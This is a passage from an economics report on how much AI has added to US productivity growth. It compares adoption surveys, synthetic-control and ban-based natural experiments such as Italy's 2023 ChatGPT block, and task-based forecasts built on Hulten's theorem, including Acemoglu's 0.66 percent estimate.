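| U.S. Census Bureau | Firms using AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | Workers who say they use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US firms whose executives report using any of several AI technologies | 78% |
| McKinsey, in Barr | Mostly large firms using AI in at least one function | 88% |

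Firm size explains much of the spread in estimates of AI adoption. The Census Bureau's headline rate counts every firm equally, and most firms are small. Among businesses with more than 250 employees, the rate is about 30 percent. Workers also use chatbots without their employer's involvement, and sometimes without its knowledge.

The survey questions also differ. Yotzov and his colleagues gave executives a list that included data processing with machine learning, image creation and robotics, which may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, points out that data sources differ in whether they record firms that invent AI or firms that use it, and that the choice of source can change a study's conclusions.

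### From adopting firms to the whole economy

If AI made firms employing 20 percent of workers 4 percent more productive and had no effect on other firms, it would raise national labor productivity by 0.20 × 4, or 0.8 percent. Spread over three years, this one-time rise in the level of productivity would add about 0.27 points a year to growth, a third of the 0.8-point acceleration since the 2010s.

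The next table repeats the calculation with other adoption rates, and with the 0.4 percent gain implied by the executives' answers.

| Share of workers in adopting firms | Each adopter gains 0.4 percent | Each adopter gains 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03 points a year | 0.27 points a year |
| 32% | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 78% | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The bottom-right figure is larger than the entire acceleration, which shows the danger of combining numbers from different studies. A firm may count among the 78 percent because a few employees draft emails with a chatbot, and such a firm is unlikely to gain 4 percent. The adoption rate and the effect have to refer to the same kind of use.

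Only new adoption adds to growth, so we must also subtract adoption from before the period. According to earlier Census research that Yotzov and his colleagues cite, firms with 9 percent of employment already used AI in February 2024. If the share was 32 percent at the end of 2025, it rose by 23 points. If adopting firms each became 4 percent more productive, that increase added 0.9 percent to productivity in a little under two years, or about 0.5 points a year. The new wording of the question probably inflates this figure.

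A further correction, weighting adopters by their share of output instead of employment, raises the estimate because adopters tend to produce more per worker. If adopters have 20 percent of employment and produce 30 percent more per worker than other firms, they account for about 25 percent of output. A 4 percent gain at these firms then produces a national gain of 1.0 percent instead of 0.8.

**Sales taken from rivals.** The calculation so far assumes that AI doesn't affect the other firms. But if the chair maker uses AI to write better advertisements and wins customers from a rival, its sales per worker rise while the rival's fall. A comparison of the two counts both changes as AI's benefit. Firm studies therefore have the same missing intercept as industry comparisons. The national gain is

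national gain = adopters' share × measured gap + effect on non-adopters

The table applies this to a measured gap of 4 percent and an adopters' share of 20 percent.

| True effect on non-adopters, percent | True effect on adopters, percent | National gain, percent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

Non-adopters are four-fifths of this economy, so a loss of just 0.8 percent among them cancels the whole gain, and firm studies would have trouble detecting a loss that small. Baslandze and her colleagues give some reason to worry about such losses, since they found the largest gains at firms that used AI to develop products or to reach and serve customers. Better products add to national output, but winning customers from competitors mostly doesn't.

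**Spillovers.** Non-adopters may also gain, as when a supplier's AI makes its parts cheaper or a worker brings new methods from a previous job. McElheran and her colleagues estimated that manufacturing plants without AI had about 40 percent higher labor productivity if other plants in the same company used it. That estimate relies on the same kind of instrument as the 44 percent loss, so it deserves the same doubt. A positive effect is still plausible, because one factory can easily share what it learns with another.

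**Reallocation between firms.** Workers who move to more productive firms also raise national productivity. If adopters produce 130 chairs per worker and others produce 100, moving 1 percent of all workers to the adopters raises the national average by about 0.3 percent. A study that measures productivity only within each firm leaves out this gain.

The Danish results suggest that few workers had moved to firms that adopted AI by the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out growth in hours of more than 2 percent at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, relative to others. If American adopters employ 20 percent of workers and grew by no more than that, at most 0.4 percent of workers moved to them, which would add about 0.1 percent to national productivity. The upper limit could be higher now that firms use AI more.

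New firms may matter more than movement between existing ones. Yotzov and colleagues and Baslandze and colleagues both surveyed existing firms, and both teams note that their surveys would miss jobs or growth that companies founded to use AI could add. An event study would also miss these companies, because a firm that has used AI since its founding has no earlier record for comparison, though its output still counts in the national total.

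## Synthetic controls and bans on AI tools as natural experiments

Comparing whole countries would capture effects that studies of firms leave out, such as start-ups and sales taken from rivals, because national output includes them. The difficulty is finding a country that resembles the United States but has no AI. When economists study other large events, they often construct a comparison country from a weighted average of several real ones, called a synthetic control.

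### Building a synthetic control

Alberto Abadie, an economist at MIT, developed the synthetic control method with several co-authors and describes it in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2020). A researcher first picks the treated unit, the country or region that experienced the event, and a donor pool of similar places that did not. The researcher then assigns each donor a weight so that the weighted average matches the treated unit's past. Applying the same weights to the donors' later data gives an estimate of what would have happened without the event. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual outcome and that estimate.

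In symbols, the economist chooses the weights w(j) that minimize

Σ(h) v(h) × [X(h, treated) − Σ(j) w(j) × X(h, j)]²

X(h, j) is the value of characteristic h in donor j before the event, such as its growth in a past year or its investment rate, and v(h) is the importance of matching that characteristic. The donor weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, so the synthetic country's characteristics stay within the range of the donors' characteristics.

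The table shows invented productivity growth rates, in percent a year, for a country treated in 2023 and three donors.

| Period | Country A | Country B | Country C | Treated country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 2013–2017 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 2018–2022 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2023–2026 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Suppose the three past periods count equally. A simple average of the donors gives growth of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.7 percent in those periods, and its squared errors add up to 0.77. An equal mix of A and B gives 1.5, 1.5 and 2.0 percent, and its squared errors add up to 0.03. A mix of 60 percent A and 40 percent B matches all three periods exactly, so those are the weights, and C gets zero. That mix grew 1.4 percent a year after 2022 (0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2.0), while the treated country grew 2.2 percent, so the estimated effect is 0.8 percentage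 points. The simple average would have given an estimate of 1.2 points.

Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on West Germany's GDP per head. Synthetic West Germany was 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands, and the other 11 countries in the donor pool had no weight. Its GDP per head averaged $15,802 in the 1980s, almost the same as West Germany's $15,809, while the simple average of the donors was $13,669. After 1990 West Germany fell behind its synthetic version, which suggests that reunification lowered its GDP per head.

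### Placebo tests

With only one treated country, economists can't use the usual methods to judge whether the estimated effect is due to chance. Instead, they repeat the analysis for each donor country as if the event had happened there. If the donors often show gaps as large as the treated country's, the estimated effect could easily be noise.

Some donors are hard to match even before the event, and these produce large gaps afterward for no interesting reason. Abadie and his co-authors therefore compare countries by the ratio

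typical gap after the event ÷ typical gap before it

where the typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap. A country that missed its synthetic version by 0.2 points before the event and 0.8 after has a ratio of 4. One that missed by 0.5 and then 1.0 has a ratio of only 2, although its later gap is larger.

The p-value is the share of countries, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated country's. It can't be lower than one in four with three donors, or one in 17 (about 6 percent) with Germany's 16. Reaching 5 percent requires at least 19 donors.

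Economists can also move the event to an earlier date, as in the industry comparisons. When Abadie and his co-authors pretended that reunification had happened in 1980, the synthetic country still tracked West Germany until about 1990, when a gap opened. This makes the original result more believable.

The United States can be the treated unit too. *Synthetic Control Method with Mixed Frequency Data* (2026) applies a variant of the method to the tax cuts of December 2017, using 14 other large economies as donors, and finds that US growth rose above that of the synthetic United States. With 14 donors, a placebo test cannot give a p-value below about 7 percent, even if the US effect is larger than every placebo effect.

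### Synthetic difference-in-differences

A weighted average of donor countries can't grow faster than the fastest-growing donor, so a synthetic control can't match a country that has always grown faster than all its donors. The United States is close to this case. Blandin and colleagues calculate that from 1995 to 2025 productivity rose 89 percent in the United States and 30 percent in Europe, or about 2.1 and 0.9 percent a year.

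Synthetic difference-in-differences allows for a lasting lead by comparing changes:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − Σ(j) w(j) × (donor j after − donor j before)

Suppose US productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.3 percent while the donors' weighted average growth rose from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The gap widened from 1 point to 1.6 points, so the estimated effect is 0.6 points.

The method also weights time periods, so the "before" average favors those most useful for predicting the donors' later results. These are usually recent, as *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) explains in applying the method to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Another term in the minimization spreads the weight over more donors. The economist must still assume that the US lead would have stayed the same without AI.

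### Why there is no untreated donor for the United States

Donor countries in a synthetic control should not have experienced the event being studied, but every rich country uses AI. In surveys by Blandin and colleagues in early 2026, 43 percent of US workers used generative AI at work, compared with 26 to 36 percent in six European countries. US workers spent 5 percent of their work hours using it, and workers in the European countries spent 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

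A comparison with Europe would therefore measure only the effect of using AI more than Europe does. It would capture 44 to 70 percent of AI's full effect if that effect is proportional to hours of use, but only 16 to 40 percent if it is proportional to the share of workers who use AI. A measured gap of 0.4 points could then reflect a true effect of 0.6 to 2.5 points.

Dropping every country with wide access to AI from the comparison group would leave places such as China, Russia and Iran, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. These economies are very different from the American one, and Abadie warns against averaging dissimilar countries even when the average fits. They have also been exposed to AI. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) finds that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries that prohibited it.

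The American boom also affects the donors. Asian factories that make chips and servers for US data centers add to their own countries' GDP, and Europeans who own American technology shares may spend some of their gains. Both make the donors grow faster, which makes the measured gap too small. But if AI companies draw investment away from Europe, donors there grow more slowly, which makes the gap too large.

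AI also has no clear starting date. Spending on data centers took off more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and many firms adopted AI later still. When people react to an event early, Abadie advises choosing a date before any effect could have begun. An early date doesn't by itself bias the estimate, because the method lets the effect be zero at first and grow later. Here, however, it would attribute to AI the whole pickup that began in mid-2022.

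The years just before that date are also poor for matching. During the pandemic, many European governments paid firms to keep idle workers while American firms laid them off, which moved output per worker in different directions. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices far more in Europe than in the United States.

The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* reports that productivity grew 2.2 percent in the United States and 0.4 percent in France in 2024. It barely changed in Canada and fell in Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy. Whatever weights an economist gave these six donor countries, productivity in the synthetic United States would have grown no more than 0.4 percent that year. The gap between the actual and synthetic United States would be at least 1.8 percentage points, more than twice the whole US acceleration since the 2010s. Most American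 firms made little use of AI in 2024, so most of the gap must have other causes.

Abadie recommends removing donors that suffered large shocks of their own. Here that would remove most of Europe, and with it most of the countries that resemble the United States.

### Published applications to AI

Very few studies appear to have used synthetic controls to estimate AI's effect on a whole economy. Most published work covers software developers, websites or single industries. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) comes closest to a cross-country estimate. It applies three methods to data from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, to compare 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT at launch with 27 where it did not.

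| Estimated effect, per 100,000 people | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads of code | 742 | +899 | +595 | +646 |
| Software projects | 1,098 | +1,657 | +465 | +205 |
| Developer accounts | 527 | +579 | +14 | +52 |

In a plain difference-in-differences comparison, ChatGPT appears to have more than doubled the number of developer accounts. A much more likely explanation is that accounts were already growing faster in the countries that got ChatGPT, many of which are rich. When the comparison countries were weighted to match past growth, the estimated effect shrank to between 3 and 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

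The estimated effect on uploads persisted under synthetic difference-in-differences, but an 87 percent increase is hard to believe so soon after launch. The paper describes only two quarters of data after launch, and ChatGPT was available for just one month of the first. Its observation counts imply 16 quarters of data instead of the 13 it describes, so it may cover a longer period. Matching 11 earlier quarters with 27 donors also makes it easy to get a good fit by chance. The study shows how much the choice of method matters, but it is weak evidence about the size of ChatGPT's effect.

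Two other studies apply the methods on a smaller scale. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) builds a synthetic comparison for each US bank that adopted generative AI, and dates adoption by the bank's first mention of it in filings with the US securities regulator. These dates are rough, because a bank may mention AI to please investors well before its staff use it, or use it for months without mentioning it.

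*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) has a clearer start date for AI use, because the platform added an AI writing tool in some countries and not in others. Its synthetic control consists of English-language petitions from Australia, India and New Zealand. Petitions written after the tool was added were longer and used a wider vocabulary than the synthetic control, but they were no more likely to achieve their aims. Counting lines of code or pages of text can therefore show a large gain from AI even when the results people care about haven't improved.

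### Comparing sectors across countries

Economists can avoid some of these problems by comparing sectors within each country and then checking whether the pattern is stronger where people use AI more. Comparing sectors removes the effect of any shock that hits a whole country equally, such as a recession.

*International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, by Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed, compares the United States with Europe. In the United States, productivity in the three sectors most exposed to AI has grown 3.7 percent a year since early 2024, compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy. Across the European Union as a whole, Davis found no link between a sector's exposure to AI and its productivity growth. But use of Anthropic's Claude per person there is about half the American level. The link was stronger in European countries that used Claude more, and the United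 States fits the same pattern.

Blandin and colleagues compared industries in 29 European countries, measuring AI use by the share of firms that had adopted it rather than by exposure. Industries with 10 percentage points more adoption had 2.2 to 5.2 percent more productivity growth in total from 2022 to 2024, depending on which industries and outliers they included. They found a link of similar size in the United States.

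These estimates seem too large to be the effect of AI alone. They imply that an industry where 20 percent of firms used AI gained 4 to 10 percent in two years over an industry where none did, when most firms were only starting to use it. The energy shock could explain part of the link, since it hurt energy-intensive industries most, and these probably use less AI than software or finance. The economists call their result a correlation, as does Davis.

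Even if the link is causal, these comparisons have the same missing intercept as those between American industries.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. It restored access on April 28 after making changes. The ban came without warning and had nothing to do with the economy. Firms did not choose it and it has an exact date, so it avoids two problems that affect most studies of AI.

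Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and the four working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. Italian users' overall output did not change significantly, but they became about a third less likely to close an issue (resolve a reported bug or request). Less experienced Italian users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, after which the effect shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, or that it had been distracting them.

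An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a very different main result. Among about 8,000 professional users, the chance of releasing new software fell by half for two working days and then recovered. The two versions studied the same ban but gave opposite impressions of its effect, using different samples and measures of output.

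In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the ban, Italian users' coding activity fell 6.4 percent relative to that of the French and Portuguese users, and they took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages. Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's window was too short, because software projects go through weeks of design, coding and testing.

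A longer window gives the effect more time to appear, but it also increases the chance that other events in Italy will affect the results. Both teams calculated their standard errors as if each user were a separate experiment, although the ban affected one country once. If Italian universities held exams that April, thousands of users would have coded less at the same time. With only three countries in the longer study, a placebo test that ranked them could not give a p-value below one in three.

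Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that Italian companies highly exposed to AI lost about 9 percent of their stock market value during the ban, relative to less exposed companies and to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9 percent is a difference between companies, not a national loss.

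The fall in share prices during the ChatGPT ban was too large to reflect a month of lost productivity. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit lowers its value by only about 0.6 percent. Investors were probably reacting to the risk of stricter regulation, which would also explain why the shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned.

A later paper by the same team, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), gives more direct evidence on work. It reports that financial analysts based in Italy used AI less during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Forecasts also became less accurate. This suggests that ChatGPT may already have been helping some professionals four months after its release.

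### From a month's ban to the long run

The Italian results can't be scaled up into an estimate of AI's contribution to growth, because Italians lost access to only one chatbot. GitHub Copilot kept working, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped within days. The banned version of ChatGPT was also far weaker than today's AI systems.

Users also didn't adjust to the ban as they would to a permanent loss. Most expected ChatGPT to return, so firms had no reason to hire extra staff or buy other software. A sudden ban is therefore more disruptive than never having had the tool, just as a power cut stops a factory that would have run on steam if electricity had never existed.

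On the other hand, few firms had reorganized around AI by April 2023, so the ban could not remove the later gains that the J-curve predicts. An estimate based on a month-long ban in the first year therefore overstates AI's value in some ways and understates it in others, and the Italian data do not show which error is larger.

### What staggered access could still provide

Companies often release AI tools in some countries before others, and governments regulate them at different times. Google's Bard chatbot reached the European Union only in July 2023, months after its first release. Longer delays would be more informative because firms would have time to adjust. But people waiting for one chatbot can use another, so a delay measures only the value of the extra tool.

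Bans within organizations provide more cases. By April 2023, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, had banned AI-generated posts, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026). But these communities chose to ban them, perhaps because AI was causing them more trouble than it caused others, so comparing them with communities that had no ban raises the same selection problem as studies of firms.

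National productivity is too noisy to show the effect of most such differences. Suppose AI adds 0.4 points a year to productivity growth, and a new law halves its use in one country, which lowers growth by 0.2 points. If the growth gap between that country and its synthetic control varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1 point a year, it would take (2 × 1 ÷ 0.2)² = 100 years of data for the effect to reach two standard errors. The same law might cut the output of call centers or software firms by several percent, which economists could detect in a few years.

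Abadie points out that the weights depend only on data from before the event, so researchers can also publish them before such a law takes effect. This would prevent them from choosing donors to get the answer they want.

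## Building an economy-wide estimate from task-level gains

Country comparisons look for AI's effect in national output, while task-based estimates start with individual tasks. Economists measure how much time or money AI saves on particular tasks, such as answering a customer or writing a report, and multiply the savings by the share of the economy those tasks make up. Experimenters can choose at random who gets the AI tool, which keeps the results from being skewed by better workers choosing to use it. But the economy-wide figure is an estimate of what AI should add to productivity, not a measurement of what it has added.

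### Hulten's theorem

The rule for adding up the gains comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. In its simplest form,

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose AI cuts costs by 20 percent on a set of tasks that account for a tenth of GDP. The economy can then produce the same output with 2 percent fewer resources (0.10 × 0.20). If the freed workers and equipment go to equally valuable uses, output rises by about 2 percent.

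Hulten's theorem leaves out the job changes and price changes that follow when a task gets cheaper. In a competitive economy, a worker adds about as much in one job as in the next best one, so moving a few workers barely changes total output. The theorem is therefore exact only for small improvements. It also holds the amounts of labor and capital fixed, which is why the gain counts as TFP.

### Railroads and the next-best alternative

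In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel did a similar calculation for American railroads. Without railroads, much of the country's freight would still have moved by river, canal and wagon. Fogel estimated what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 that way and subtracted what it cost by rail. The difference, which he called the social saving, was only a few percent of national output.

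AI's contribution to a task is the saving over the best method available without it. For a report writer, that method is a search engine and a template. This is the counterfactual needed to attribute productivity growth to AI, applied to a single task.

When savings are large, the estimate also depends on how much work we count. Suppose the chair maker buys 1,000 design drawings a year at $100 each, and AI cuts the price to $70. The saving on those 1,000 drawings is $30,000. If the lower price leads the firm to order 2,000 drawings, Fogel's method multiplies the $30 saving by the new quantity and gets $60,000. The firm would not have bought the second thousand at $100 each, so it values them at less than that, and the true gain lies between the two figures. The figures are close when savings are small but far apart for some AI forecasts.

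### How Acemoglu gets 0.66 percent

The best-known application to AI is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used four inputs.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of 19,265 job tasks, weighted by wages |
| Share of those tasks where AI will pay within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
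| Labor cost saved on each | 27% | The average of two experiments |
| Labor's share of total cost | 53.5% | Industry accounts |

Multiplying the first two factors gives 4.6 percent of GDP, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of 14.4 percent. The TFP gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Some articles instead quote 0.71 percent, which comes from the April 2024 draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reproduces that draft's abstract. The whole difference comes from labor's share of cost, which the draft put at 57 percent.

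Acemoglu thinks that 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In a second estimate, he assumes that 27 percent of the affected tasks are hard ones, such as decisions that depend heavily on context, and that AI saves only 7 percent of labor costs on those. This lowers the average saving to about 22 percent and the total gain to 0.53 percent.

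Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, including the capital deepening that follows a TFP gain, and by up to 1.56 percent if firms invested as heavily as in earlier automation. Bontadini and colleagues express his forecast as 0.12 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year. If the forecast is right, AI can account for only a small part of the 0.8-point acceleration since the 2010s.

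Acemoglu calls his estimate of AI's productivity gains an upper bound, but it includes only the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply and from helping people do them better. He leaves out faster scientific research, which he doesn't expect to matter much within ten years, and new kinds of work. New work could raise GDP without making people better off. In a very speculative calculation based on social media, he estimates that AI could raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent.

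### The experiments behind the 27 percent

Acemoglu reviews three experiments.

| Experiment | Task | AI tool | Time saved or speed gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Programming a web server in JavaScript | GitHub Copilot | 55.8% |
| Noy and Zhang | Short workplace writing tasks | ChatGPT-3.5 | 40% |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer support chats | A custom assistant | 14% |

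His 27 percent is the average of the last two. He leaves out the programming experiment because Copilot had been trained heavily on that kind of task. Including it raises the ten-year gain to 0.89 percent.

The customer support study is the only one of the three from a working business. The company gave some of its staff an AI assistant that suggests replies. The 14 percent gain is an average, and the gains went mostly to less skilled staff, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Customers rated the service slightly lower, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

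Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, point out that the gain in the same study grew as staff got used to the tool and settled at around 25 percent after three months. Using 25 percent instead of 14 would raise Acemoglu's total from 0.66 to about 0.8 percent. The details of any one experiment therefore affect the total less than the other inputs do.

### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. The table shows the effect of replacing his inputs with theirs, first separately and then together.

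| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Labor's share of cost 57% instead of 53.5% | 0.7% |
| Labor cost saving 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% |
| AI pays for 50% of exposed tasks instead of 23% | 1.4% |
| Exposed tasks 60% of GDP instead of 20% | 2.0% |
| All four | 6.8% |

Changing any single input doesn't bring the estimate close to 6.8 percent. But because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderately optimistic values for all of them produce a much higher total. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year with their lowest value for every input and 1.24 with their highest.

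The 60 percent figure affects the estimate most and is the hardest to defend. It comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires, whereas the 20 percent comes from ratings of whether AI could speed up specific tasks. A job may rely heavily on abilities that AI has but include few tasks that AI can shorten by 40 percent.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the share of tasks where using AI is profitable. The 23 percent figure is for computer vision at current costs, so using it for the next ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. The vision study's share would rise to about 30 percent if costs fell 10 percent a year, about 50 percent if they fell 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they fell 50 percent a year. Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips lower only part of the cost of a task, since firms also pay for programming and data. But he concedes that extending a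 vision study to all AI is "not an innocuous step". The share is probably higher for chatbots, because one subscription covers hundreds of tasks, while a company may need a vision system built for a single job.

Other forecasters replace that input with the share of firms that will adopt AI. The OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) assumes a 30 percent gain on exposed tasks. It projects that by 2034 about 30 percent of US firms would use AI in their core business if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60 percent if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did. Depending on that speed and on how capable the software becomes, it estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of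 TFP. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), which covers 65 US industries, estimates a gain of up to 0.9 points of TFP.

*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, reports that the AI company Anthropic applied Acemoglu's framework to records of how people use Claude and forecast that AI would add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

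| Forecast | What it measures | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.07–1.24 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | TFP | Up to 0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Labor productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US productivity | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | Productivity | 0.7–1.8 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | GDP, including other automation | 1.5–3.4 |

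Bontadini and colleagues put the top of the published range at 3.5 points, a figure also from McKinsey. It includes the effects of automation technologies other than AI, so it is not comparable with the rest. The TFP rows look smaller than the labor productivity rows partly because they leave out the extra investment that follows a TFP gain. With a capital share of 0.4, a TFP gain of 0.9 points eventually becomes a labor productivity gain of 1.5 points.

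### An experiment that leads to 20 percent

All of these forecasts depend on how good AI will be. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, December 2025) tried to measure how the savings grow as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes each, and were randomly assigned one of 13 AI models or no AI. People with AI earned 81 percent more per minute, which mostly reflects speed because the base pay per task was fixed. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent.

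Merali then put these results into Acemoglu's formula. The next table makes the changes in sequence, starting from the draft's inputs.

| Step | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's draft inputs | 0.7% |
| Assume AI pays on every exposed task, instead of 23% of them | 3.1% |
| Raise the gain on each task from 27% to 81% | 9.2% |
| Add five years of model progress, which raises it to 175% | 19.9% |

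The first step relies on the argument that running a language model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. The model itself does cost that little to run, but firms also have to choose tools, connect them to their data and train people. If AI were cost-effective for only 23 percent of the exposed tasks, the final figure would be 4.6 percent.

The last two steps have a different problem. Hulten's formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent, but 175 percent is a gain in output per hour. A consultant who writes 2.75 reports in the time it used to take to write one spends 64 percent less time on each. Using 64 percent as the cost saving instead gives a total of about 7 percent.

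The 7 and 20 percent estimates differ for the same reason as the chair maker's $30,000 and $60,000. The lower estimate counts gains only on the reports people would have written anyway. The higher one assumes that people keep spending as many hours on reports and that the extra reports are worth as much as the original ones. If clients don't want 2.75 times as many reports, the gain is closer to 7 percent. Even 7 percent is more than ten times Acemoglu's figure.

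The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. It extends a trend from about three years of models only to the middle of the decade, and continuing to the tenth year would raise the gain on each task above 300 percent. But it could be too high, because newer models helped much less with tasks that involved several steps and outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Time on those tasks fell about 5 percent a year, which could be due to chance, compared with 11 percent for analysis and writing. However, participants used only basic chatbots, which Merali notes were far less capable than the AI agents already on sale.

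### How much time workers say they save

Surveys can replace some of these assumptions with workers' own reports. In November 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked a national sample of US workers how many extra hours they would have needed the previous week to do the same work without generative AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), users reported saving 5.4 percent of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4 percent. The three economists used this figure, along with data on wages and hours, in a model of the whole economy and estimated that the time saved would raise productivity by 1.1 percent.

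The researchers later revised the 2024 figures after changing the order of the survey questions. In the current series, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of hours saved rose from 1.6 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* shows a small dip in the third quarter of 2025.

These numbers allow a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. By mid-2026 people were using generative AI for 6.3 percent of all working hours. By their own account, the same work would have taken 8.5 percent of hours without it (6.3 plus 2.2), so AI saved them about 26 percent of the time, almost exactly Acemoglu's 27 percent. The difference is in the share of work affected, which he expected to be only 4.6 percent of GDP after ten years. Multiplying the 2.2 percent by his labor share of 53.5 percent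 gives a TFP gain of 1.2 percent after three and a half years, nearly twice his forecast for the decade.

A gain of 1.2 percent over those three and a half years is about 0.3 points a year. Converting the hours as Bick et al. did in 2024 gives about 1.7 percent, or 0.5 points a year. On this evidence, AI could explain 40 to 60 percent of the acceleration since the 2010s.

The official data don't show gains that large. Utilization-adjusted TFP growth has risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 2023. Something else may have held it down, but the survey answers may also be too high. Respondents guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and they count everything they did with it. A manager who had a chatbot write a ten-page summary may report saving three hours, even though nobody would have written it otherwise.

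### What happens to a saved hour

Time saved may never increase output, even if it is reported accurately. Suppose the chair maker's designers save a total of ten hours a week by having AI draft their drawings. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Stage | Hours remaining |
|---|---|
| Saved by the designers | 10 |
| After colleagues check and correct the drawings | 8 |
| After longer breaks and a slower pace | 5 |
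| After drawings that the workshop is too busy to build | 2 |

Answers to the survey question should already reflect the time users spend correcting AI's work, but not the time colleagues or customers spend finding the remaining mistakes. Checking also doesn't always improve the work. In Merali's experiment, graders gave the best models' unaided work more than 6 points out of 7, but people using those models handed in work that scored about 4.3, no better than the work of people using much weaker models.

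If an employer doesn't know that a task now takes half as long, the employee can spend the saved time on what the St. Louis Fed calls on-the-job leisure. This makes workers better off, but measured output and hours stay the same, so measured productivity does too. Merali's participants earned more by finishing quickly, but most salaried office workers don't, so experiments that pay by the task may overstate productivity gains in an ordinary office.

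**Bottlenecks.** Designing chairs faster doesn't produce more of them if the workshop is already full. The firm gains only if it expands the workshop, moves designers to other work or employs fewer designers. Cutting designers' hours raises the firm's output per hour immediately, but the country gains what Hulten's formula predicts only if those designers find equally valuable work elsewhere.

The freed workers may also end up in industries where productivity rises slowly, as Musalem describes. This shift is one reason large gains in some occupations can coexist with modest aggregate growth.

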